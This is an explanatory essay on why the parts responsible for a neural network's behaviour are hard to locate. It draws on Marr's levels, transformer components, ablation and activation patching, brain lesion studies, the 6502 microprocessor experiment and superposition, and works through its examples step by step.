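# Explaining neural networks by their physical parts, and why the responsible parts are hard to find

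## Levels of explanation, parts of a network, and distributed processing

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its output by passing numbers through many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A modern language model has billions of these connections. A training procedure sets their strengths automatically, adjusting them little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The builders can then look up every number in the finished system and still be unable to explain how it translates a sentence or recalls a capital city.

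Interpretability researchers try to explain how neural networks work. One of their long-standing aims, which neuroscientists share, is to explain a behaviour by finding the parts responsible for it, such as particular neurons, connections or layers. These parts are often hard to find, because many parts tend to contribute to a single behaviour and each of them also contributes to many others. Whether this makes such explanations impossible or only laborious depends a good deal on what "part" and "responsible" mean, and researchers use both words in several ways.

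### Marr's three levels

Most discussions of levels of explanation start from David Marr, who worked on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s. He held that we have to understand an information-processing machine at three levels, which he explained in *The Philosophy and the Approach* using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The register adds. It adds, rather than multiplies, because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, nor does sorting them into two piles and paying for each pile separately, and returning an item cancels its price. Marr called it a theorem that these conditions define addition. (Strictly they define any commutative group, and a register that dropped back to zero at every hundred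 dollars would satisfy them too. His point survives: one can argue about which operation is the right one without opening the machine.)

The next level, representation and algorithm, covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it performs on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice affects which tasks are easy. Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, binary does the reverse, and Roman numerals make multiplication difficult. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine.

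The implementation level concerns the physical device that carries out the procedure. A register full of transistors may follow the same algorithm as a child with a pencil. Marr also mentions a working tic-tac-toe machine made of Tinkertoys, a children's building set.

An implementation-level answer identifies which part does a particular job. For the register, it might be that this wire takes the carry from the units column to the tens column. Such an answer also implies what goes wrong when the part breaks. If the wire is cut, 27 plus 15 comes out as 32. For a language model, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of a claim that certain neurons encode whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The matching algorithmic claim would be that the model finds the subject, determines its number, then picks a verb to agree with it. The computational claim would be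 only that the model can complete sentences grammatically.

Marr thought the three levels were loosely coupled, so that some facts are explained at one level and not at another. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb is explained mainly by the physical machinery of the eye. The Necker cube is a line drawing that flips between two three-dimensional readings. Somewhere in the brain there must be a network with two stable states, but few people would be satisfied with an explanation that left out the two readings. Marr also warned against inferring the algorithm from recordings of neurons before knowing what the neurons have to compute. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) presented a formula for filtering an image alongside a piece of retina and a silicon chip that both compute roughly that formula. He answered "not really" to the question of whether the levels are really independent, although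 he thought the computational theory was rather independent of the other two.

Interpretability has mostly started from the other end, with implementation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, and He and colleagues both find that much of the field's work is at this level. But "implementation" means something different for software than it did for cash registers.

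### What counts as physical in a piece of software

The neurons in a language model are numbers that a program computes, rather than cells like those in a brain, and the strengths of the connections are numbers that the program stores. Ku and colleagues still treat the individual artificial neuron as the fundamental unit of the implementation level, and He and colleagues list neural units, attention heads, weights and layers as parts of that level.

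Others take the physical level to be the hardware, such as processors and memory chips. In their view, a group of artificial neurons that jointly performs a task belongs to the algorithm. Marr's own test seems to support them. By that test, a procedure is distinct from the device running it if the same procedure can run on different devices, and anyone can copy a trained network from one make of processor to another and get the same answers, apart from rounding. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper about assessing consciousness in AI systems, follows this usage when it gives Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards as three implementations of one sorting task.

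Much of this disagreement goes away once one specifies which system is being discussed, because the same network can belong to different levels depending on where the system's boundary is drawn. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) use the example of DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. When they analyze DQN as a whole, its goal is to earn reward, its algorithm is a learning rule called Q-learning, and its neural network is part of the implementation. When they analyze the network by itself, the algorithm is convolution, the operation the network uses to process images, and the implementation is the choice between a CPU and a GPU.

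Marr had earlier used a division that suits software better. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) counted four levels, splitting the bottom one into basic components, such as transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses, and the mechanisms above them, such as adders, multipliers and memories. Marr and Poggio give the same four in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) makes a related case for a level of computational architecture between algorithm and hardware, because vacuum tubes, relays and integrated circuits can all realise one architecture. An artificial neuron fits this middle level well. It is more like an adder than a transistor, because it is a definite device that the algorithm is committed to, and it can itself run on more than one kind of hardware. In a three-level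 scheme, the middle level has to be grouped with either the algorithm or the hardware, and people have done both.

From here on, "implementation level" means neurons, weights and their connections. This usage has a precedent, since Poggio, Marr's collaborator, recalled that their scheme grew out of an earlier one whose three levels were single cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. It also matches where researchers intervene, because an experimenter who wants to know how a model recalls a fact switches off neurons rather than memory chips. "Physical part" is therefore a slightly loose term here, meaning a concrete item that takes part in the computation rather than an object one could pick up.

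Under either usage, anyone who has the model's files has the bare facts about implementation, because the files contain every weight. But a list of the weights does not show what functions they serve. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially, since one can call its internal vectors the representations and its whole run from input to output the algorithm without learning anything about what the vectors represent.

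### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it uses the vector at the last position to score every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

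The vector at a given position runs through the whole stack, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Layers do not replace it; they add to it. Each layer makes two kinds of addition. An attention head forms a weighted average of information from the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions, and they move it forward only, so nothing computed at the second word of a prompt can depend on the fourth. The other addition comes from a block called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and contains the units usually meant by "neurons". If *x* is the vector that enters the block, neuron *i* computes a single number, its activation,

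*aᵢ = g(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)*,

where *wᵢ* is the neuron's list of incoming weights, *wᵢ · x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products, *bᵢ* is a constant, and *g* is a simple curve that flattens out low values. The neuron then adds *aᵢvᵢ* to the stream, where *vᵢ* is its list of outgoing weights. So the incoming weights fix what the neuron responds to, and the outgoing weights fix what it contributes when it responds.

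Interpretability researchers have used GPT-2 small since OpenAI released it in 2019 because it is manageable. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, and its residual stream is 768 numbers wide. In total, it has 144 heads, 36,864 neurons and about 124 million weights. Below, "component" means any part that one can single out and intervene on, from one weight up to a layer.

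This design both helps and hinders the search for responsible parts. Every head and neuron adds its output to the same stream, so an experimenter can subtract one contribution and leave the rest of the sum in place. But each component also takes its input from the combined output of everything before it, and the architecture does not separate one function from another.

### Local and distributed codes

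Suppose a network represents which of four items, A, B, C or D, is present. A local code uses four units, one for each item, while a distributed code can use two units and represent each item as a pattern of activity across both.

| Item | Local code (four units) | Distributed code (two units) | Distributed code with its first unit stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 00 | 00, still A |
| B | 0100 | 01 | 01, still B |
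| C | 0010 | 10 | 00, now the pattern for A |
| D | 0001 | 11 | 01, now the pattern for B |

In the local code, the third unit represents C, and silencing that unit loses C and nothing else. In the distributed code, no single unit represents C. Silencing the first unit damages both C and D, making each look like a different item rather than disappear. An experimenter who tested only C would therefore report that the first unit stores C, while one who tested only A would report that it does nothing.

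One reason to expect distributed codes is that they can represent more items with the same number of units. With *n* on-off units, a local code can represent *n* items and a distributed code 2ⁿ, so twenty units can represent 20 items with a local code and 1,048,576 with a distributed code.

Whether a code is local also depends on what we take it to represent. Suppose the four items are a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The first unit now stands for colour and the second for shape, so a code that is distributed over objects is local for properties. Whether a code is local also depends on the choice of units. Let two neurons have activations *a₁ = s + t* and *a₂ = s − t*, where *s* and *t* are the strengths of two properties of the input. Each neuron's activation depends on both properties, but half the sum of the activations equals *s*, and half the difference equals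 *t*. Each property has its own direction in the space of possible activations, but these directions don't line up with the neurons. Researchers use the word *feature* for a property that a network represents, often as a direction of this kind.

In the extreme case of local representation, which neuroscientists call a grandmother neuron, a hypothetical cell responds when and only when one perceives or thinks of one's grandmother. He et al. cite similar cases, including a human neuron selective for pictures of the actress Halle Berry and for her written name, an artificial neuron that tracks the sentiment of a text, and another that detects aeroplanes. A selective response doesn't show that the neuron alone carries the information, since a thousand other neurons may respond to the same actress among other things. More often, a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Neuroscientists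 call this mixed selectivity, and interpretability researchers call it polysemanticity. It becomes hard to avoid when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, a condition known as superposition.

He and colleagues note that theorists of the brain see mixed selectivity as a source of flexibility and expressive power, while people who want to interpret a network see it as an obstacle. The two views are compatible, because the same property that makes a code useful to the network may make it hard to interpret one unit at a time.

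### Dividing the work and finding its place

The search for responsible parts has two steps, which the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson named decomposition and localization. Decomposition breaks an activity into simpler operations, and localization assigns each operation to a part. For the cash register, one would split adding into summing a pair of digits, carrying, and displaying a total, then look for the hardware that does each. The steps support each other, since failing to find any part that carries is a reason to doubt that the machine carries at all.

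The strategy works best on systems that the economist Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. Simon illustrated this with heat in a building where thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles in a room reach a common temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. One can therefore study a room over an afternoon while ignoring the others, and to study the building over a week, one needs to know only each room's average temperature. As He and colleagues report the idea, this arrangement also lets a complex system adapt one module without upsetting the rest. They mention a further claim that evolution favours modular brains because such brains use little energy. Ordinary training reduces a neural network's error on the examples without requiring it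 to keep functions apart, so one cannot assume that the network will be nearly decomposable.

Finding the responsible parts requires three conditions besides weak interaction. First, the system must actually perform the proposed operations. A register that looked up every sum in a giant table would do no carrying, so a search for the carry wire would find nothing or mislabel something else. Second, a part's job must stay the same across the situations of interest, and He and colleagues caution that a component's role may change with task and context. Third, other parts must not take over when one fails. If several parts can do the same job (redundancy), removing any one of them may change nothing, which makes each look idle.

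Neuroscientists often begin localizing a function by comparing responses to two kinds of stimuli, such as looking for brain regions that respond more to faces than to objects. Researchers can make the same comparison in a neural network using two sets of prompts. As He and colleagues point out, the result is a correlation. It shows which parts are active during a task, but researchers have to interfere with those parts to find out whether the task needs them.

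### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablation interferes with a network by removing a component's contribution. The experimenter chooses a behaviour and a number that measures it, such as how much higher the model scores "Paris" than "Warsaw" after the prompt "The capital of France is". She records this number on a normal run, then again on a run with the same prompt but with one component's output overwritten. In the second run, all later layers compute from the altered stream. The effect of the ablation is the drop in the number, averaged over many prompts.

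The result of replacing a component's output depends heavily on the replacement value. Zero is the obvious choice, but a neuron whose activation is normally around 5 almost never outputs zero, so later layers receive an input unlike anything in training and may go wrong for that reason alone. Using the component's average over many inputs keeps the signal at its usual size and removes only what varies from input to input. Using its value from another prompt is more natural still, but removes only what distinguishes the two prompts. He and colleagues also list random noise among the replacements in use. Each replacement tests something slightly different, so a component can matter under one and not under another.

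Activation patching, or swapping, turns the last option into an experiment. It uses two prompts of the same length that differ only in the detail of interest, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is".

1. Run the model on the France prompt and save the activations of every component at every position.
2. Run it on the Poland prompt and record the margin by which "Paris" beats "Warsaw", which will normally be negative.
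3. Run the Poland prompt again, but at one chosen component and position paste in the activation saved from the France run. Let everything downstream recompute.
4. See how far the margin has moved towards its value on the France prompt.

If the margin is 4 on the France prompt and −4 on the Poland prompt, and the patch raises it from −4 to 2, the patch has restored 6 of the 8 points between them, or 75 per cent. Repeating this for each component and position shows only where the difference between France and Poland affects the answer. A component that recognises questions about capitals does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it has no effect, even if the answer depends on it.

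One can also patch in reverse, pasting Poland activations into the France run to test whether the right answer survives the loss of the France signal there. The two directions can give different results. He and colleagues describe this in terms of sufficiency and necessity. A successful swap shows that altering a component is enough to alter the behaviour, but the same behaviour might still arise in another way. If two heads are redundant, for example, pasting the France signal into either one may be enough to produce "Paris", while pasting Poland activations into just one of them during the France run may leave the answer unchanged.

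Researchers often combine such results to propose a circuit, a subgraph of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. To test it, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how well the circuit performs alone. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely this performance matches the full model's. If the right answer's margin over the alternative is 4 in the full model and 3.5 in the circuit alone, one common measure gives a faithfulness of 87.5 per cent.

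### Three senses of "located"

The claim that a piece of knowledge is located in some part of a network can be representational, causal or editable. In the representational sense, one can recover the information from a small set of units, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the information from the units' activations. In the causal sense, intervening on a small set of components, by ablation or patching, changes the behaviour that expresses the knowledge. In the editable sense, changing a small set of weights changes that knowledge. The test is to make the change and check that the new answer holds up when the question is reworded and that unrelated answers stay the same. Authors easily confuse these senses because all three would identify the same part in a machine where each part has one job, such as a cash register.

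A network's behavior need not come from a small group of its parts. For example, a hypothetical transformer could complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because hundreds of heads and neurons each make that answer slightly more likely, with no small group of them producing it alone.

The first neuron is active at the end of the prompt whenever "Paris" is the coming answer, so a probe can read the answer from this neuron alone with perfect accuracy. But its outgoing weights are almost zero, so ablating it does not change the answer. It is also a poor place to edit the fact, because it is active for every question whose answer is Paris, and giving it new outgoing weights would also disturb where the model says the Eiffel Tower is. The knowledge is therefore located in this neuron only in the representational sense.

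Another neuron responds to the word "capital" and adds a signal that later heads need to retrieve any capital city. Silencing it removes "Paris" from the output, so the neuron is a cause of that answer. But it activates at the second word of the prompt, and information in a transformer moves only from earlier words to later ones, so its activation there is the same whether France or Poland follows. No probe could find "Paris" in that activation. Changing the neuron's weights would alter the signal in the same way for every country, so it can't be used to edit a single fact about France.

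The last neuron, in a late layer, is inactive on this prompt, so a probe finds nothing in it and ablating it has no effect. An engineer then changes its incoming weights so that it responds to the combination of "capital" and "France", and its outgoing weights so that it adds a large push towards "Rome". In a model the size of GPT-2 small, this means changing 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, or roughly one in 80,000 of the model's weights. The model now gives Rome as the capital of France and answers as before about Poland. The edit worked even though the neuron held nothing about France beforehand. The hundreds of small contributions to "Paris" are all still there, but the push towards "Rome" outweighs them.

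## Lesion studies of brains and of a fully known computer chip

Neuroscientists were destroying parts of brains to learn what those parts do long before anyone could ablate an artificial neuron. Their conclusions are hard to check because nobody already knows what each part does. Engineers know how a computer chip works, so the method is easier to test on a chip.

### Lashley's search for the maze memory

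In *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, the American psychologist Karl Lashley (1930) reported his attempts to find where a rat's brain stores what it has learned. In one experiment, described in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, he taught 19 rats the way out of a maze, destroyed between 14 and 50 per cent of each rat's cortex (the brain's outer layer), and tested whether they still knew the way. He found no single place that held the memory. Rats with more damage did worse, and equal amounts of damage did equal harm anywhere in the cortex. If the memory had been stored in one place, only the rats with damage there should have lost it.

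Lashley drew two principles from results of this kind, and W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes his definitions. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part to carry out functions lost when another part is destroyed. Mass action means that performance falls in proportion to the amount of tissue destroyed. The damage needed to impair performance depended on the test. Rats in a complex maze got worse once a lesion exceeded 15 per cent of the cortex, while rats in a simpler maze coped with losses of up to 50 per cent.

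Lashley called specialization in the cortex "an indisputable fact", and one of his own experiments showed it. Rats that had learned to choose between two alleys by their brightness lost the habit only after injury to the visual area at the back of the cortex. But destroying this area also made rats lose the maze habit, as did destroying any other area of equal size. Trained rats still ran the maze correctly after Lashley blinded them, and rats that were already blind when they learned the maze lost the habit when he destroyed their visual area. So the area must have contributed something to the maze habit besides vision.

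Lashley mentioned two possible explanations for the maze results. There may be no cells specialized for the habit, or there may be many, scattered evenly through the cortex, so that a lesion of a given size removes about the same number of them wherever it falls. Lashley went on to argue that memory is a property of the total mass of tissue, but lesions that vary only in size and location do not show which explanation is correct.

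Later researchers mostly kept Lashley's idea that memories are distributed, but dropped his idea that the tissue storing them is interchangeable. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) finds that his view of memories as distributed within functional areas of the cortex has become firmly established. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* supports an even wider distribution. It found the cells belonging to one memory in many connected regions, and switching on one group of these cells with light also activated groups elsewhere. These are particular cells, though, rather than interchangeable pieces of tissue.

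Some memories also depend on a very small part of the brain. An animal that hears a tone before each puff of air to its eye learns to blink at the tone. According to *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria*, small lesions in the interpositus nucleus, a cluster of cells deep in the cerebellum, permanently abolish this learned blink. *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* notes that not everyone accepts that the memory is stored in the cerebellum. A lesion alone can't show whether the damaged tissue stored the memory or relayed signals needed to recall it, but in either case other tissue does not take over its role.

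Lashley speculated that if one could slice off the cortex, turn it back to front and let the fibres reconnect at random, behaviour might hardly suffer. *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* contrasts this with the view of Sperry, who worked under Lashley and held that individual neurons and connections have specific functions. Sperry's best-known evidence came from amphibians. After he rotated their eyes by 180 degrees, they kept striking in the wrong direction for food and never learned to correct it.

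### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage, can't choose where the damage occurs, so they compare patients across tasks. The patient known as H.M., who had lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery, could repeat a string of digits immediately but formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned new material about as well as anyone. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which each patient does well on the task the other does poorly, a double dissociation. They have long used it as their standard argument that two tasks rely on separate parts of the brain.

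A deficit in only one direction would prove little, because the lost task might be the harder one, as the complex maze was for Lashley's rats. The opposite deficits of H.M. and K.F. rule this out. Suppose both tasks draw on a single resource, damage leaves an amount *R* of it, and the task scores *f(R)* and *g(R)* both rise with *R*. H.M. was better than K.F. at repeating digits, so he must have had a larger *R*. He should then have been at least as good as K.F. at forming lasting memories, but he was far worse.

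So the two patients' injuries must differ in kind as well as in amount. Martha Farah (1994) argued in *Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* that also concluding that each task has its own part relies on what she called the locality assumption, which is that damage to one part doesn't change how the other parts work.

One of her counterexamples was a small artificial network she built with James McClelland. It stored what things look like in one group of units and what they are for in another. Its descriptions of living things were mostly visual, while those of man-made objects mixed visual and functional information more evenly. Damage to the visual units therefore mainly harmed knowledge of living things, and damage to the functional units mainly harmed knowledge of objects. The network thus showed a double dissociation between living things and objects, even though it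 had no part dedicated to either. Damage to the visual units also impaired what the network knew about the functions of living things, because the functional units, though intact, had come to depend on support from the visual units.

David Plaut (1995) made a similar point about reading in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*. His network worked out the meaning of a written word and then its pronunciation. A direct pathway took the spelling to a rough meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" units pulled that rough meaning towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Concrete words such as "tent" had more features of meaning than abstract words such as "loss", so the clean-up worked better for them. Damaging the direct pathway impaired abstract words more, because the clean-up could still correct many of the concrete ones. Severely damaging the clean-up loop impaired concrete words more.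 The two kinds of damage had these opposite effects even though both pathways handled every word.

He also repeated lesions of the same size in the same place, removing randomly chosen connections each time. The results varied enough to make him wary of theories that rest on single patients. His network did contain two pathways that do different things, so the double dissociation was a sign of some real division of labour, but not the division between concrete and abstract words that the patients' scores would suggest.

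### From selective cells to patterns across a population

Recordings seemed to offer a more direct way to find specialized parts. In *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients who had electrodes in their brains before epilepsy surgery. Some neurons, including the "Halle Berry neuron", responded to very different pictures of one person or landmark and to almost nothing else. But the team had sampled only about a thousand of the brain's vast number of units, and had shown each patient only some tens of people and objects. If only one neuron responded to each person or landmark, the team would have had almost no chance of recording from that neuron while showing a matching picture. Many other neurons probably respond to the same person or landmark, and each neuron probably also responds to things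 the team didn't show.

James Haxby and colleagues (2001) looked for information in the pattern of activity across a region instead. In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, they scanned people looking at faces, houses, cats, shoes and other categories. They compared each category's pattern in one half of the data with the patterns in the other half, and the best match usually identified the category correctly. This still worked when they left out the places that responded most strongly to the categories being compared. A region that responds most to faces may therefore also carry information about shoes, but researchers who looked only for peak responses would label it a face area.

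The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, has since recorded activity across most of the mouse brain during a single task. For *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) inserted 699 probes into 139 mice in 12 laboratories, covering 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units. Many of these mixed the signals of several neurons, but 75,708 passed strict tests for being a single neuron. On each trial, a pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct turn, or a burst of noise and a wait for a wrong one.

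How widely a signal appeared depended on the variable:

| Variable | When measured | How widely found |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the visual stimulus | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% in any region |
| Choice of left or right | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons, in cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | Nearly every region |
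| Speed of the wheel | From 200 ms before to 1 s after movement began | 163 of the 201 regions in the main analysis |

The stimulus thus had the narrowest representation. Its signal followed a recognisable route, reaching the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, the primary visual cortex after about 42, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 or more. Even so, Meshulam and colleagues found a difference between left and right trials in 104 regions when they pooled the neurons in each region and compared their joint activity. Pooling can reveal a weak signal that is spread over many cells and easy to miss when each cell is tested alone.

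They conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from recordings alone. The map shows where the choice is represented, but some regions may receive a copy of a decision made in others. The reward signal may largely reflect licking. The paper itself cites experiments in which silencing regions with decision-related activity had little effect on behaviour.

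### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. Engineers had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out how the processor's 3,510 transistors were connected. They used this to build a simulation that shows the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment, and that can boot real games.

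Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on, and checked whether the console still drew the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
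| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the chip's total.)

The usual reasoning would assign the 186 transistors in the second row to particular games. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong would be a Donkey Kong transistor. If the loss of another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading", and we can check their claim because the chip's design is known. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, for whatever program is running. The games differ in their instructions, which are stored on the game cartridge and not in the processor's transistors.

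Marr's cash register shows how a general-purpose part can look specialized. If the carry wire is stuck on, the register always carries. It still adds 27 and 15 correctly, because that sum needs a carry, but it gives 37 for 12 plus 15. Now suppose two shops use such registers and sell goods in pairs. In the first, every price ends in 5 or more, so every sum needs the carry and the bills are correct. In the second, every price ends in 4 or less, so every bill is 10 too high. An experimenter who treated the two shops as behaviours in a lesion study would conclude that the wire serves the second shop, even though that shop never needs a carry. If the experimenter had cut the wire instead, they would have picked the first shop.

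The lesion data on the chip cover every transistor in all three games, more than 10,000 results in total. But each result shows only whether a game starts with a particular transistor stuck on. The results don't describe addition, and they are little help in predicting what would happen with a fourth game. Jonas and Kording set a higher standard for understanding a part. One should be able to describe its inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other well enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Engineers can do this for the chip's adder. They can also explain how logic gates make up the adder, and how the adder works with the registers, which hold numbers, and the decoder, which interprets instructions.

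The other methods did little better. The activity of five transistors was strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none had a direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps its running result, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals, some matched the chip's clock and another matched the signal for reading and writing memory. Those are real parts of how the chip works, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them because they already knew what to look for.

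### Would a better lesion study have worked?

One objection is that a video game is a poor choice of behaviour, because starting one uses most of what the processor can do and drawing a first frame is a crude measure of success. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say that lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step, or if the experimenter had controlled exactly which code it ran. For example, if removing a transistor breaks a program that only adds but not one that only copies numbers, that transistor is a good candidate for part of an adder. But to design that comparison, the experimenter must already suspect that the chip has an adder, so lesions are more useful for testing such an idea than for finding it. Jonas and Kording defend using games by pointing out that neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to use one function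 in isolation either. People who ablate language models have more freedom, because they can choose any input.

Chips also tolerate damage much less well than brains do. Removing any one of nearly half of the 6502's transistors stops every game from working, while Lashley's rats could lose a good deal of cortex before they did measurably worse in even a complex maze. Some small nervous systems are closer to the chip, in that removing a single neuron can visibly change the behaviour of a worm or a fly. But greater tolerance hardly makes lesions easier to interpret. If a rat behaves normally after losing a region, the region may have nothing to do with the task, another region may be able to do its job, or the brain may have reorganised during recovery. The chip can't reorganise, so in this respect its lesions are easier to interpret than any made in a brain.

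The most promising suggestion is to remove larger pieces, since a single transistor may be too small to have a recognizable function of its own, while the arithmetic unit has an obvious one. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling a whole block, such as the console's separate graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. Their three games would still be of limited use, because losing the arithmetic unit or the decoder would presumably stop all of them. Researchers would need programs that use the blocks differently, and they would need to know where each block begins and ends. The designers' plans show these boundaries for the 6502, but Jonas and Kording point out that anatomists have to draw them for the brain, and even specialists disagree about where they go.

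Even a successful experiment of this kind would show only that the graphics chip is necessary for drawing the picture, not how it turns the processor's commands into an image. Lashley complained in 1930 that asking where functions are localized had produced "a meaningless answer". He said the better question was how specialized areas produce the behaviour associated with them.

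## Mathematical results on shared and redundant parts

Lashley could never rule out that the rat's memory of the maze was stored in a specific place that his lesions had missed. This doubt is weaker for a small enough artificial network, because all its weights fit on one page.

### Sixteen statements in one set of weights

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) trained such a network to judge sixteen statements about animals, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Eight input units carried a binary code for the animal and eight carried a code for the property. These fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit. The network had 73 adjustable numbers, made up of 68 connections and 5 constants. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network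 also correctly accepted the new statement "Cats have legs" and rejected the new statement "Cats have scales".

No part of this network stores "Dogs have fur" on its own. The answer depends on all four hidden units, and so do the other fifteen answers. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new fact. (Two training runs can end in quite different weights even on the same list, so this comparison adds little.)

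Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have slept is closed, and that the train he claims to have taken no longer runs. Clouseau could infer from either fact that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume that the question of which one he used has an answer. Ramsey and colleagues argue that the same question makes no sense for their network, because the same weights hold every statement and produce every answer. They conclude that if human memory works this way, beliefs don't exist, just as phlogiston turned out not to exist, but they leave open whether it does. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument of its kind.

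One reply is that separate states may reappear at a higher level of description. A computer may scatter a sentence across many memory addresses, where nobody inspecting the addresses would notice it, but a programmer can still erase only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their network might contain such a hidden code, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Some critics proposed that each belief is a pattern of activity across the four hidden units, since the pattern is different for each statement. Ramsey and colleagues answered that a pattern lasts only while the network is processing the statement, whereas people hold beliefs for years. Other critics proposed that each belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce a pattern. The reply was that the same weights underlie all these dispositions, so one cannot be at work while another is idle.

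That last answer seems right for whole statements such as "dogs have fur", which have no separable contribution, but "dogs" alone does have one. Each hidden unit first adds up its inputs, so "dogs" contributes the same four numbers to the hidden units in every statement about dogs.

The network can also lose one belief at a time without storing each belief in its own place. It has 73 adjustable numbers and only 16 answers to preserve, so in general some combination of small changes to many weights will shift one answer while leaving the other fifteen almost unchanged.

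### Three features in two neurons

Features can share neurons much as these statements share weights. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trace the modern theory of this sharing, called superposition, to Elhage and colleagues (2022), who trained small networks to pass many features through fewer neurons and then recover them. In the trained networks, some features had their own dimension, others shared dimensions, and the rest were dropped. In one of the shared arrangements, the features formed a triangle, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

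Let two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, along the directions

*u*_A = (1, 0), *u*_B = (−1/2, √3/2), *u*_C = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The first number in each pair is the activation of neuron 1 and the second that of neuron 2. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −1/2. If the features have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, the neurons' joint activation is *h* = *a u*_A + *b u*_B + *c u*_C. To read feature A, the next layer takes the dot product of *h* with *u*_A and gets

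*a* − (*b* + *c*)/2.

The second term is interference from the other two features. If only A is active, with strength 1, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. This works because the interference is always negative and, when only one feature is active, affects only readings that should be zero.

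When A and B are both active at strength 1, each lowers the other's reading, and the readings for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU corrects C's reading to 0 but doesn't change those for A and B, which are too low but still positive. If B's strength is only 0.4, its reading falls to −0.1 and the ReLU sets it to 0. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and *h* is (0, 0), so no readout can distinguish this case from one where no features are active.

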